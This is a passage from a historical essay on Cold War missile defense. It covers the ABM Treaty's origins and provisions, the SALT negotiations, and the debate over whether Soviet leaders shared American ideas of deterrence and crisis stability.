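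On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment by Margaret Chase Smith that would have stopped spending on Safeguard. The tie was enough to defeat the amendment, and Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against it. The administration also saw Safeguard as something to trade in talks with Moscow. The Army completed only the North Dakota site, which operated for a few months in 1975 and 1976. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1997), Safeguard never showed promise as an effective defense even of American missiles and served mainly to perfect software.

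### Did each side build because the other did?

The best evidence for McNamara's account is still that the United States developed decoys and MIRVs partly to get through Soviet defenses. Besides the Moscow system, those defenses seemed to include one near Leningrad and across the western Soviet Union, which McNamara told Johnson might have been for shooting down bombers, missiles or both. The Soviet ABM system also helped bring about the American one. In an editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Thin Anti-Ballistic-Missile System* (1967), *The Christian Science Monitor* judged that the Soviet system had played "no small part" in the decision.

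But analysts concluded that the second Soviet system was no major threat to American missiles, and the Moscow system remained small. The United States still deployed its first MIRVs in 1970 and kept adding them after the ABM Treaty had limited Soviet defenses. By then the Air Force and Navy wanted MIRVs for other reasons, such as covering more targets. "Mad momentum" explains this buildup better than action and reaction does. A review of McNamara's later book in The New York Review of Books criticized him for ignoring the military institutions that produce such pressure.

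The number of Soviet missiles fits the theory less well. The United States stopped adding ICBMs in 1967. Downs reported that the Soviet Union more than doubled its own that year, to over 700. By 1972 it had about 1,500. The Soviet buildup was already under way when McNamara announced Sentinel, so Sentinel cannot have caused it. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, later said that the Soviets built up whether the United States built up or slowed down.

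Defenders of the theory can answer that Moscow was reacting late to the American buildup of the early 1960s and to its humiliation over Cuba. This is plausible, because missiles take years to design and build. But if a reaction can come at any time and take any form, almost every new weapon counts as one. According to Arms Control Wonk, Wohlstetter called the idea a "portentous tautology" in 1974. He also found that from 1962 American intelligence had repeatedly underestimated how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would build, whereas McNamara had blamed the arms race on overestimates. Both could be right, because McNamara was describing the fears of 1961 and Wohlstetter was describing later forecasts.

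The theory therefore explains some weapon choices, such as decoys and MIRVs, better than it explains how many missiles each side built. McNamara was wrong to say that actions "necessarily" trigger reactions. His narrower claim, that the Soviet Union would not let an American defense take away its ability to retaliate, was never tested, because the United States never built a heavy defense.

### What Moscow and Beijing could have learned

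Soviet officials had reason to doubt that the San Francisco speech described settled American doctrine. McNamara called a heavy defense futile but ordered radars and interceptors that could become part of one. According to Time, General Wheeler, the senior American military officer, had told Congress in January 1967 that a heavy system would keep Soviet leaders from concluding that the United States would never "pre-empt," or strike first. Wheeler saw this uncertainty as an advantage, while McNamara feared how the Soviet Union would respond to such a defense. McNamara left the Pentagon in early 1968.

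The events of 1969 were better evidence of American beliefs. Nixon had no obligation to McNamara and had campaigned for more defense, yet he publicly rejected a nationwide shield against the Soviet Union, partly because of how it would look to Moscow. Half the Senate then opposed even a defense of missile silos. Many senators were thinking about cost or voters near the sites, so their votes do not prove that they shared a theory of stability. But Moscow could see that a heavy American defense had become politically unlikely.

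In October 1967 Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense who thought Chinese leaders were cautious, said that Sentinel was meant to emphasize the "unique disparity" between American and Chinese nuclear forces and to preserve the "credibility of our option for a nuclear response," according to the Congressional Record. The United States was planning to protect itself from Chinese retaliation while telling Moscow that neither superpower should try to escape the other's. A Chinese reader could conclude that Washington would accept mutual vulnerability only with a country strong enough to impose it. In *Narrowing the U.S.-China Gap on Missile Defense*, Zhao (2020) still expected Chinese worries about American defenses to fuel China's nuclear modernization.

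## From Soviet refusal to the ABM Treaty, 1968–1972

Almost a year after Glassboro, Johnson still had no date for talks. On 2 May 1968 he proposed to Kosygin that they announce negotiations on offensive and defensive missiles while the United Nations was debating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would bar more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Kosygin replied seven weeks later, on 21 June, that he hoped the two governments could soon exchange views "more concretely," according to the State Department. The next day Johnson proposed making the announcement on 1 July, when governments would begin signing the treaty. Kosygin accepted on 27 June.

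That same day Gromyko told the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament, that the government was ready to discuss limits on offensive and defensive strategic weapons, including anti-missile systems. He also attacked "theoreticians" who called disarmament an illusion. He may have meant the Chinese leaders, who accused Moscow of giving in to Washington, or Soviet officers who opposed the talks. If he meant the officers, the remark supports Dobrynin's hint in 1967 that officials in Moscow were still arguing.

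The US Senate had voted three days earlier to fund Sentinel, and supporters of missile defense later argued that this vote persuaded the Soviet Union to negotiate. The letters weaken that argument, because Kosygin was moving toward talks on 21 June, before the Senate voted. The American program as a whole may still have influenced him, since it had been under way for years.

On 18 August 1968 the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, approved a letter from Kosygin to Johnson. The letter (Kosygin 1968, *Text of letter from Chairman of the USSR Council of Minister*) proposed opening negotiations in Geneva on 30 September and announcing the date on 22 August. The talks would cover offensive missiles and missile defenses together, as Kosygin had demanded at Glassboro. But on 17 August the Politburo had decided to invade Czechoslovakia. Troops crossed the border on the night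 of 20 August, and Johnson canceled the announcement.

The offer of talks may have been meant to soften the American reaction to the invasion, but Soviet interest continued afterward. The State Department's *Index* to its documents on the failed summit lists Soviet interest in a meeting late in 1968 and Nixon's opposition to one. According to Russian Life (2007), the Soviet Foreign Ministry said again on 20 January 1969, the day Nixon took office, that it was willing to discuss limits. Nixon first ordered a long review of American policy. He was ready to talk in June, but Moscow did not agree on a date until October. Dobrynin told an American official that year that the American delay, along with American charges that the Soviet Union was building for a first strike, had caused great distrust in Moscow.

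### Why Moscow agreed to talk

The Soviet missile force had grown quickly since Glassboro, and by the time the talks opened, the Soviet Union had about as many ICBMs as the United States. A freeze would now confirm that equality. Downs thought the Soviet general staff would never have accepted the talks unless Soviet leaders were sure they could bargain from strength.

This growth explains Moscow's willingness to discuss offensive weapons better than its willingness to give up defenses. Soviet missile defense was going badly. Work on the Moscow system slowed in 1968, and the Soviet Union eventually built only about half the launchers it had planned. The United States, meanwhile, was testing more advanced interceptors and radars, and would probably have won a race to build defenses. Kosygin also disliked the cost of these systems, which a race would have raised.

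Some Soviet scientists argued for limits from inside the system. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the party leadership in July 1967, a month after Glassboro, urging it to accept the American proposal on ABMs. He asked permission to publish an article on the subject, and the party refused. His letter shows that the argument had reached the top of the party by then, but not that it persuaded anyone there.

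Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, who took part in Soviet arms control work, described in *The Big Five* (1995) how the government prepared for the talks. The Politburo set up a commission under Dmitry Ustinov, the party secretary in charge of the arms industry. It included the defense minister, the foreign minister, the heads of the KGB and the government's military-industrial commission, and the president of the Academy of Sciences. Their agencies had to agree on a position before the delegation could present it, so the position could reflect several motives.

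The Soviet military tightly controlled information about its weapons. During the talks, General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer present, told an American delegate that there was no need to discuss such details in front of the Soviet civilians. A Soviet diplomat could therefore sincerely support a limit without knowing how the weapons worked or how the generals planned to use them.

### The Helsinki statement

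The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet delegation. Raymond Garthoff, the executive secretary of the American delegation, later published part of the Soviet opening statement. In it, the Soviets said that even a country attacked first would certainly be able to strike back with crushing force, so starting a nuclear war would be suicide.

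This statement acknowledged mutual vulnerability as a fact. Marshal Zakharov had told an American attaché much the same in 1966, but now Soviet diplomats said it formally on behalf of their government. The statement was compatible with either view of missile defense, since a government that believed retaliation was certain could want to keep it so or hope that better defenses would one day change that.

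In January 1970 Smith, the head of the American delegation, told Nixon that the Soviet Union had reversed the view of ABMs it expressed at Glassboro (*Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)*). Kosygin had defended ABMs there in 1967 as a way to save lives. Soviet delegates now said that such systems could play an offensive role "by raising doubts about the inevitability of retaliation." That is the central claim in the theory of crisis stability, and it does not depend on the cost of the weapons.

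Smith's memorandum is a summary, and he added "destabilizing" in parentheses after "offensive" to explain the word. This may make the Soviet statement sound closer to American theory than it was. Soviet writers had long said that weapons were dangerous in the hands of an aggressor, and a delegate could say that an American shield would help an American attack without thinking that a Soviet shield was dangerous. The Soviet delegates also had a reason to argue against ABMs in late 1969, because the United States had just decided to build some.

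In May 1969, six months before the Helsinki talks, Major General V. I. Zemskov wrote in the restricted edition of *Military Thought* that one side could upset the nuclear balance by building a highly effective missile defense while the other lagged far behind. So at least one senior Soviet officer had used the argument among his colleagues, when he was not trying to influence Americans. But he worried about falling behind in defenses, and a country can also solve that problem by building more of them.

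The Soviet government therefore seems to have agreed to negotiate about defenses before it accepted the argument that they could make war more likely. It had agreed to negotiate by late June 1968, and the letters between Kosygin and Johnson contain no new theory that would explain the decision. The argument appears in Soviet military writing in May 1969 and in the talks that November, though Soviet officials may have believed it earlier without writing it down.

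The American delegates wanted to show that the United States could survive an attack and did not plan to make one. TIME's *Smiles and Suspicion at SALT* described an effort to persuade the Russians that Washington sought only the ability to retaliate. This was close to Nixon's official policy of "sufficiency." Pietrzyk's *The Decline of Arms Control* (1986) explained that one aim of the policy was to give the Soviet Union no incentive to strike first in a crisis. Another aim, which showed that Nixon also cared about the balance of power, was to prevent the Soviet Union from gaining the ability to do considerably more damage than it would suffer.

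### Defending capitals, missile fields or nothing

In Vienna in April 1970, the American delegation proposed two ways to limit ABMs. Either each country could defend only its capital, where the leaders who would order retaliation worked, or neither could have any ABMs. The Soviet delegation accepted the capital-only option within about a week. Kissinger, by then Nixon's national security adviser, had apparently expected a refusal, according to the National Security Archive.

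The Americans were in an awkward position because the Soviet Union already had a system around Moscow, while the United States was building its defenses around missile silos and Congress did not want to pay for a system around Washington. In 1971 the Americans changed their proposal and asked to keep Safeguard at up to four sites while the Soviet Union kept only its Moscow system. The Soviet delegates objected that this was unequal.

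Schelling's reasoning would have favored defending silos over capitals, because defenses around a capital also protect millions of civilians and could become part of a larger defense system. Each government instead asked to keep what it was already building, which suggests that interests influenced its position more than doctrine did.

A complete ban on missile defenses would have best preserved each side's ability to retaliate, but it would also have ended the defense of missile silos. Smith had asked Nixon in January 1970 to keep the option of a ban open, and some Soviet delegates showed interest in it in the summer of 1971. Nixon decided that August not to pursue it.

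The talks also survived escalations of the Vietnam War, although Kosygin had said at Glassboro that he saw little chance of success while the war continued. When American troops entered Cambodia in the spring of 1970, the Soviet delegates responded with harsh words on 6 May but kept negotiating. Smith (1970), in *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation*, called their reaction "the minimum one could expect" and saw it as a sign that Moscow was serious. Two years later, Nixon mined North Vietnam's harbors two weeks before the Moscow summit, but Brezhnev still received him.

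### The governments change places

In 1967 Kosygin would not discuss limits on defenses unless they came with limits on offensive weapons. In December 1970 his government proposed a treaty on ABMs alone, and the Americans refused to sign one without limits on offensive missiles.

The balance of forces explains this reversal well. In 1967 the United States had far more missiles, and the Soviet Union was the only one deploying a defense. By the end of 1970 the United States had stopped adding missile launchers and was building a more advanced defense, while the Soviet Union was adding missiles every month. Each government wanted first of all to stop the program in which its rival was gaining. Beliefs may still have mattered, since a government that feared ABMs would also want to limit them quickly. But a Soviet government that had fully accepted American theory would also have worried that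 its own missile buildup would make the United States fear a first strike.

Kissinger and Dobrynin settled the question privately, without telling most of the negotiators. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger described Dobrynin as flexible "within the scope of discretion granted him by his government." In March 1971 Secretary of State William Rogers told Smith that Nixon "definitely wanted an agreement" but that the delegation should show no urgency (Smith, *Memorandum for the File*, 1971). Smith learned of the private deal only the day before it was announced.

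On 20 May 1971 the two governments announced that they would concentrate that year on an agreement to limit ABMs, and that they would agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons together with it. Moscow therefore got a full treaty on defenses before one on missiles, but Washington got some limits on missiles at the same time as the ABM treaty.

The two countries still had to decide how many missile defense sites to allow. According to the State Department, Dobrynin asked early in 1972 whether the United States would accept the Soviet proposal if it could also have two sites, without having to put one at Washington. Kissinger would not yet change the American position. That spring the two countries agreed that each could have one site at its capital and one at a missile field.

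American officials also disagreed about whether to limit all missile defenses, including those based on technologies that did not yet exist, or only those that used interceptors and radars. In a 1971 message to the president, *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*, Smith called this question more important than the number of interceptors. He asked whether the purpose of a treaty was to provide "greater stability by assuring maintenance of retaliatory capability." If it was, a laser that could destroy missiles would be just as dangerous as an interceptor. The two governments later agreed to discuss specific limits if such systems appeared.

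### What the treaty prohibited

Under the central rule, in Article I, each country promised not to deploy ABMs to defend its whole territory, "not to provide a base for such a defense," and not to defend any single region except where Article III allowed it.

Article III allowed two sites, each within a 150-kilometer radius. One would surround the capital and the other would contain ICBM silos. Each could have up to 100 interceptors on 100 launchers. In a separate statement, the governments agreed to keep the centers of the two areas at least 1,300 kilometers apart, so that the sites could not easily combine to protect one large region.

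Article III also limited radars. At the capital, all ABM radars had to fit into no more than six areas, each three kilometers across. The missile field could have two large radars and 18 smaller ones. These limits mattered because a large radar takes years to build, while a factory can produce interceptors much faster and in secret. A country that already had the radars for a national defense could add the interceptors before its rival had time to respond.

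Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of ABMs based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. A fixed site can cover only a limited area, and satellites can find and count its launchers. A country could gather mobile interceptors around its cities in a crisis, and interceptors in space might attack missiles almost anywhere.

Article VI barred both countries from giving weapons built for other purposes, such as antiaircraft missiles, the ability to stop strategic missiles, and from testing them for that purpose. The rule addressed a practical worry, since American analysts had spent years trying to decide whether a Soviet air-defense system was really an ABM system. The article also required each country to place new early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outward, where they could warn of an attack but were poorly placed to guide interceptors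 over the interior.

Each government would check the other's compliance mainly with satellites, which avoided the question of inspectors that had divided the two sides since the 1950s. Article XII banned interference with these satellites and deliberate concealment that would hinder verification. Article XIII created a joint commission to discuss doubts about compliance.

The treaty had no end date, but under Article XV either country could withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardized that country's supreme interests. Smith told the Soviet delegation on 9 May 1972 that the United States could have grounds to leave if the two countries failed to reach a fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years. The United States was therefore willing to end the limits on defenses if Soviet missiles became too threatening.

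In July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a protocol that limited each country to one missile defense site. The Soviet Union kept its defense of Moscow, and the United States kept its defense of a missile field in North Dakota. Each could switch once to the other kind of site, but neither did. The United States soon gave up even the defense the treaty allowed. The Harvard Center for Science and International Affairs' *U.S. Arms Control Objectives and the Implications for Ballistic Missile Defense* (1980) describes how the treaty led directly to the decline of a program that had seemed secure in 1969.

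### Vulnerability in the preamble

In the treaty's preamble, the two governments agreed that nuclear war would devastate all mankind. They said limiting ABMs would help curb the race in offensive arms and reduce the risk of nuclear war. The first reason is about arms-race stability. The second could refer to crisis stability, but the preamble does not explain how missile defense might make war more likely.

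It does not mention vulnerability, deterrence or retaliation either. A Soviet official who thought a perfect defense would be good for mankind could accept every sentence of it, as long as he believed that the defenses available in 1972 would lead to more missiles and more danger.

Article I had more practical effect than the preamble. Each government gave up a nationwide missile defense and so remained vulnerable to the other's missiles, without having to acknowledge it. The treaty did not limit defenses against bombers or shelters for civilians, and the Soviet Union kept spending heavily on both.

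### Missiles and warheads

The Interim Agreement, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed on the same day, froze the number of missile launchers for five years.

| Limits agreed in 1972 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---:|---:|
| ABM interceptors at deployment sites | 200 | 200 |
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers, at most | 710 | 950 |
| Warheads on each missile | no limit | no limit |

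Each country had to retire older launchers to reach its maximum for submarines. The Soviet Union could therefore have about 2,350 launchers in all, and the United States about 1,700. The agreement did not cover bombers, of which the United States had more.

The lack of a limit on warheads mattered more than the difference in launchers. The United States planned to put three warheads on each of 550 of its 1,000 Minuteman missiles, which would raise the force from 1,000 warheads to 2,100 without adding silos. One submarine carrying 16 of the new Poseidon missiles, each with ten warheads, could fire 160 warheads at Moscow, where the treaty allowed only 100 interceptors.

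Both governments had proposed limits on MIRVs in 1970. The Americans wanted to ban testing and deployment and asked for inspections. They had already tested MIRVs, so a ban on tests would have kept the Soviet Union from catching up. The Soviets wanted to ban production and deployment but not testing, and refused inspectors. That would have let them keep developing MIRVs while the United States had to stop making them. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, calls the result the Nixon administration's "MIRV-mistake."

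The failure to limit MIRVs was a serious problem for crisis stability because accurate MIRVs favor the side that strikes first. The ABM Treaty made missiles that survived a first strike more likely to reach their targets, but it did not help more of them survive, although submarines reduced the danger.

### How the two governments explained the agreements at home

In its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), Kissinger's office prepared answers to the expected criticism that the treaty left the United States with a "worthless" defense of its ICBMs and a "useless" defense of Washington. The office's answer was that Congress would not have paid for the full Safeguard system anyway, and that the Soviet Union could have built a comprehensive defense if there had been no agreement.

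The office mainly argued that the United States gave up little. It was not building more missile launchers, and no new missile submarine would be ready for years. The Soviet Union was producing eight or nine missile submarines a year. In the notes, the office concluded that the agreements would halt some Soviet programs and leave the American ones running. It also asked Congress to support new submarines and bombers.

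Kissinger's office called limits on Soviet defenses critically important because American warheads had to survive an attack and then reach their targets. This is the logic of assured retaliation, but the notes apply it only to American retaliation. The United States could leave the treaty if Soviet forces became too threatening, and until then it would have more time to develop a better defense of its silos. An official could support the treaty on these grounds without wanting Americans to remain vulnerable forever.

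On 15 June 1972, Kissinger told Congress that limiting ABMs "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems," according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. McNamara had told Kosygin much the same thing five years earlier. The Senate approved the treaty in August by 88 votes to 2.

Soviet leaders presented the agreements to their public as proof that the United States now had to treat their country as an equal. In September 1972 the defense minister, Marshal Andrei Grechko, told the leadership of the Supreme Soviet that the treaty would prevent a chain reaction between offensive and defensive weapons, which was the American argument about the arms race. He also assured them that the treaty did not limit research into defending the country against nuclear missiles.

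## Shared doctrine or converging interests: the evidence since 1972

Soviet leaders may have signed the ABM Treaty because they had come to share the American doctrine, or only because they wanted to stop an American program that was ahead of their own. These two motives should have led them to act differently after 1972.

A government that held the American doctrine would have given up all forms of damage limitation, because a rival is less able to retaliate whether its missiles are intercepted in flight or destroyed in their silos. A government that merely had an interest in the deal would have limited the defenses in which it was behind and kept everything else. This test is imperfect because many weapons have more than one use. An accurate missile, for example, can be used either to destroy silos in a first strike or to retaliate. The test therefore requires evidence of what Soviet leaders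 wanted the weapons for, as well as a list of what they built.

### Pipes and Garthoff

Americans argued bitterly about this in the late 1970s, while the Soviet Union was putting MIRVs on its largest missiles. In 1976 the director of Central Intelligence asked a group of outsiders, known as Team B, to write a rival estimate of Soviet aims. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the group and published his own case in *Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War* (1977).

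Pipes relied on Soviet military writing, including Sokolovsky's book, and found in it a doctrine with five parts: preemption, superior numbers, attacks on the enemy's weapons, the combined use of all the armed services, and defense. He argued that Soviet generals had never accepted that nuclear weapons made victory impossible, and that a country that had lost 20 million people in one war, by his figure, might judge losses differently from the United States. In October 1977 he told a dinner audience that the Soviet Union would lead in almost all aspects of nuclear arms by 1981 or 1982 (The Harvard Crimson, 1977).

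Raymond Garthoff, who had served on the American SALT delegation, answered in *Mutual Deterrence and Strategic Arms Limitation in Soviet Policy* (1978). He used the Soviet statements at Helsinki, articles from the restricted edition of *Military Thought* and speeches by party leaders. In January 1977, for example, Brezhnev had called it absurd to say that the Soviet Union sought superiority in order to strike first. Garthoff concluded that Soviet leaders accepted mutual deterrence as a fact and wanted to keep it stable. He thought generals wrote about winning because they had a duty to prepare for war in case deterrence failed.

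Each man could explain away the other's evidence. Pipes could dismiss the speeches as propaganda for foreigners, and Garthoff could treat the manuals as professional routine. The intelligence analyst Fritz Ermarth took a middle position in the CIA's *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought*. He thought Soviet planners wanted to be able to survive a nuclear war and defeat the main enemy, and expected this effort to help prevent the war.

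Under Marxist theory, a good communist could reject stability as a permanent condition and still want very much to avoid a nuclear war. The Christian Science Monitor's *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View* described the Soviet idea of history as a struggle that "knows no lasting stability" until socialism wins everywhere. But Khrushchev had declared that war with capitalist states was no longer inevitable.

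### What Soviet planners said afterward

Starting in 1990, John Hines, a former analyst in the American defense community, interviewed Soviet generals, weapons designers and party officials in Moscow. He interviewed them separately, asked them all the same questions where he could, and went back to the best-informed over several years. The interviews appear in his Edinburgh thesis and in a 1995 report he wrote with two colleagues for the Pentagon, so the two works are not independent evidence.

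Retired officers forget things and protect their reputations and their old services. Hines could not check most of what they told him, because the Soviet archives for the years after 1963 were nearly closed. His witnesses sometimes contradicted each other on important facts. Two said the Soviet Union had deployed the Dead Hand, a device that, once leaders switched it on, would automatically order retaliation if its sensors detected nuclear explosions. Two others said the high command had rejected it as too dangerous or had never put it into service.

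The witnesses agreed much more on the larger questions. They said that the Soviet leadership did not expect to win a nuclear war in any meaningful sense. In 1972, the year of the ABM Treaty, the General Staff showed Brezhnev, Kosygin and Grechko the results of a simulated American first strike, which killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 percent of the country's industry. The officers then had Brezhnev press a button to launch a practice retaliation. General Andrian Danilevich, who was there, recalled that Brezhnev turned pale, trembled and asked Grechko several times whether this was definitely an exercise.

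That is strong evidence against the idea that Soviet leaders planned to fight and win. But the same witnesses also contradicted Garthoff. Danilevich said the Soviet Union never embraced vulnerability as desirable, and Vitalii Tsygichko, who had modeled nuclear war for military intelligence, said his colleagues never even considered accepting mutual assured destruction. They regarded the nuclear balance as inherently unstable, since either side might pull ahead through better technology, and thought it was safe only if the Soviet Union was ahead. Hines suggested Garthoff had relied too much on published sources and Soviet diplomats.

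Pipes and Garthoff were partly describing different people. Grechko, the defense minister until 1976, wanted large numbers of missiles for a preemptive attack and considered it defeatist to spend money protecting them. Brezhnev, Ustinov and Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, wanted missiles that could survive an attack and retaliate. Their side won at a Defense Council meeting in July 1969, four months before SALT began. Grechko left his country house by the back door to avoid the official collecting signatures for the decision. He later signed it, but delayed carrying it out for years.

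Hines also found that Americans arguing about Soviet doctrine were partly arguing about American policy. Analysts who wanted the United States to prepare to fight a nuclear war tended to conclude that the Soviet Union was doing so. One senior strategist admitted to Hines that he had used the image of Soviet "war-fighters" to press Americans who refused to think about what would happen if deterrence failed.

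### How far the ideas traveled

The political scientist Emanuel Adler gave the best-known account of Soviet learning in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992). He described the American strategists and scientists of the 1950s and 1960s as an "epistemic community," a network of experts who share beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy they want governments to adopt. They developed the theory of stable deterrence, won over part of their own government, and then introduced the theory to Soviet experts at meetings such as Pugwash and in official talks. By the time of SALT, according to Adler, both governments shared enough of the theory to negotiate on that basis.

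This explains well why Soviet delegates at Helsinki talked about defenses that raised doubts about retaliation, even though Soviet officers had rarely reasoned that way five years earlier. It may also help explain why the treaty limited radars as well as interceptors. A government that only wanted to stop an American program could have asked for a limit on interceptors, but would have needed expert advice to see why radars mattered as much.

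Adler's account explains the decision to negotiate less well. The Soviet government agreed to talks before the new argument appears in its surviving records. The 1969 decision in favor of retaliation is a more promising case for his account, because the academy that Keldysh led had sponsored the meetings with Americans. But the decision's supporters defended it on practical, operational and economic grounds, according to Hines, and Soviet institutes had already calculated that neither side could win. The decision also concerned only the protection of Soviet missiles, and a government can make its own retaliation certain without wanting its rival's to be certain too.

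### Heavy missiles

The largest Soviet missile, which NATO called the SS-18, carried eight or ten warheads. By 1979 the Soviet Union had more than 3,000 warheads on almost 500 ICBMs with MIRVs. Americans feared that a fraction of these warheads could destroy nearly all the Minuteman silos, and in the late 1970s they began to speak of a coming "window of vulnerability." If the Soviet Union built the missiles to destroy those silos, it was trying to limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war, even while it observed a treaty that restricted missile defenses meant to do the same.

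Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, tested this fear against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who had worked on missile programs for the party's Central Committee. Podvig found that American intelligence had overestimated the missiles in several ways.

| | American estimate | Soviet records |
|---|---:|---:|
| Typical miss distance of the improved missiles deployed from 1979 | 220–280 meters | 350–430 meters |
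| Blast pressure the strongest silos could withstand, in pounds per square inch | 5,000 or more | 1,500 |
| ICBM warheads in the late 1980s | about 10,000 | 6,200–6,500 planned |

Half the warheads land within the typical miss distance, c, of their targets. If the misses scatter evenly in all directions, the chance that a warhead lands within a distance r of its target is about 1 − 0.5^((r/c)²). Suppose a warhead must land within 300 meters of a silo to destroy it. When c is 250 meters, two warheads aimed at the silo have about an 86 percent chance of destroying it, and about 140 of 1,000 silos would survive such an attack. When c is 400 meters, the chance falls to about 54 percent, and about 460 silos would survive.

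Around 1981, American intelligence credited the Soviet force with a level of silo-destroying ability that it did not reach until 1991, according to Podvig's calculations from the real data on yields and accuracy. He also showed that the Soviet Union spent its money on hardening silos and guidance systems so that missiles could be launched after a nuclear attack, and on two decades of developing mobile missiles. Soviet engineers abandoned a guided warhead that would have greatly improved accuracy. Soviet leaders approved three new missiles with MIRVs partly to satisfy the competing design bureaus.

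Podvig's case against a planned first strike is strong, but Soviet planners may have had more confidence in their missiles than his calculation implies. Unlike Podvig, Soviet officers counted a silo as destroyed if its missile could not be launched on time, and tests in the mid-1960s convinced them that an explosion on the ground up to one kilometer away could jam the door or wreck the equipment inside. By that standard, a single warhead with a typical miss of 400 meters would succeed about 99 percent of the time. This figure is too high for a real attack because the test silos were much weaker than Minuteman silos.

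They still did not think the missiles could protect their country. The United States also had submarines and bombers, and when Ustinov had an institute study a fast, low-flying attack on American silos in the early 1980s, the institute reported that the attack would probably fail. The heavy missiles are therefore weak evidence that Moscow planned to start a war, but better evidence that it had not accepted limits on attacking American forces if war came. The CIA (1986) still expected Soviet commanders to try to end a nuclear war on their own terms by neutralizing American long-range missiles.

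### Soviet doubts about retaliation

In *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long argued that Soviet leaders never felt sure they could retaliate. American missiles were becoming more accurate, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, and a quick attack on Moscow might kill the people who would order retaliation. Soviet officials therefore thought the United States might escape mutual vulnerability if the Soviet Union stopped competing.

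Several of Hines's witnesses support this. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had led a scientific committee of the Soviet missile forces, calculated that after a full American attack the country could launch only 2 percent of its missiles, or 28 from a force of 1,400 ICBMs. The missile forces' own institute estimated 10 percent. The main problem was communications, since a single military cable connected Moscow with the Far East.

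The Soviet government responded by building rockets that would fly over the missile fields and broadcast the order to launch. Kataev's papers list such rockets in service in 1984, which confirms part of what the witnesses said, though not the disputed automatic trigger. Because this solution was expensive, it is better evidence of real fear than what officers said years later.

Green and Long drew heavily on the same interviews as Hines, so their work is not independent confirmation of his. Soviet planners also had reasons to exaggerate, since a pessimistic study helped them ask for money. Even 28 missiles with several warheads each could still have destroyed many American cities. The doubts were about whether retaliation was certain, and they are not evidence that an American president would have dared to test it.

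These doubts make the shared-doctrine explanation harder to judge. A government can give up preemption if it is confident in its deterrent, but if it fears losing its weapons on the ground, it may keep the option even if it dislikes the idea, for the reason Schelling gave in his story about the burglar. According to Danilevich, the Soviet Union renounced preemption only around 1980, after it had built the radars and communications to launch while an attack was still on its way. Hines thought the military never entirely dropped preemption.

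### Shelters, Moscow and Krasnoyarsk

Soviet civil defense, which the treaty left unlimited, fits the converging-interests explanation better than the shared-doctrine one. The CIA estimated that a 40-year program of deep shelters for Soviet leaders cost the equivalent of tens of billions of dollars. By contrast, American intelligence estimated in 1978 that shelters could hold only between a tenth and a fifth of the people in Soviet cities. The leadership program could preserve the government but would leave most of the urban population exposed, so it hardly reduced the American ability to retaliate. Still, a government that believed in mutual vulnerability as a principle would have had little reason to spend so much on it.

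The Soviet Union also kept and modernized its defense of Moscow. Its engineers replaced the old system with one that had 100 interceptors, the most the treaty allowed. The new system entered full service in 1995, whereas the United States had closed its only site in 1976. The Moscow defense complied with the treaty, but the contrast suggests that Soviet leaders still thought some defense was worth paying for.

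The large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, did violate the treaty. American analysts discovered it in satellite photographs in 1983. It was hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast across Siberia, but the treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outward. Soviet officials said it tracked satellites.

Many Americans suspected that the Krasnoyarsk radar was part of a future nationwide defense, since Moscow could add interceptors quickly once the radars were ready. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict, 1982-92* had already considered whether the Soviet Union might deploy ABMs widely. But the radar was poorly suited to guiding interceptors, because it used low frequencies that a nuclear explosion in the upper atmosphere would easily disrupt. It was meant to close a gap in the warning system against missiles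 from submarines in the Pacific, and the planners chose an inland site largely because building farther north would have been much more expensive.

So the radar is poor evidence of a secret plan to defend the whole country. Soviet planners broke the treaty to save money, which shows how little weight they gave to a rule that negotiators had included to protect stability. In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation, and the Soviet government agreed to tear the radar down because by then it cared more about better relations with Washington.

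### The Soviet answer to Star Wars

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research program to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete." Recent experiments with beam weapons had encouraged him, according to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*. The program became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars." Its planners hoped to attack missiles at every stage of flight, partly with weapons in space, which the ABM Treaty banned.

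Reagan asked whether it would not be better to save lives than to avenge them, much as Kosygin had in 1967. Four days later the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, replied with the argument the Americans had made in 1967. He said that a defense might look harmless to a layman, but that the United States was also building weapons for a first strike, and a defense that could stop Soviet retaliation would disarm the Soviet Union. He recalled that the two governments had agreed in 1972 that offensive and defensive weapons were linked.

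Andropov's statement is the clearest expression of crisis stability by any Soviet leader up to then. But it does not show why Moscow accepted the idea, since the Soviet Union was behind in the relevant technology and would have opposed SDI whatever it believed. Better evidence would be a case in which Moscow led in a defensive technology and gave it up because it was dangerous, but no such case exists. A few years before Reagan's speech, a Soviet commission rejected the rocket designer Vladimir Chelomei's proposal for interceptors in space, but because it doubted they would work.

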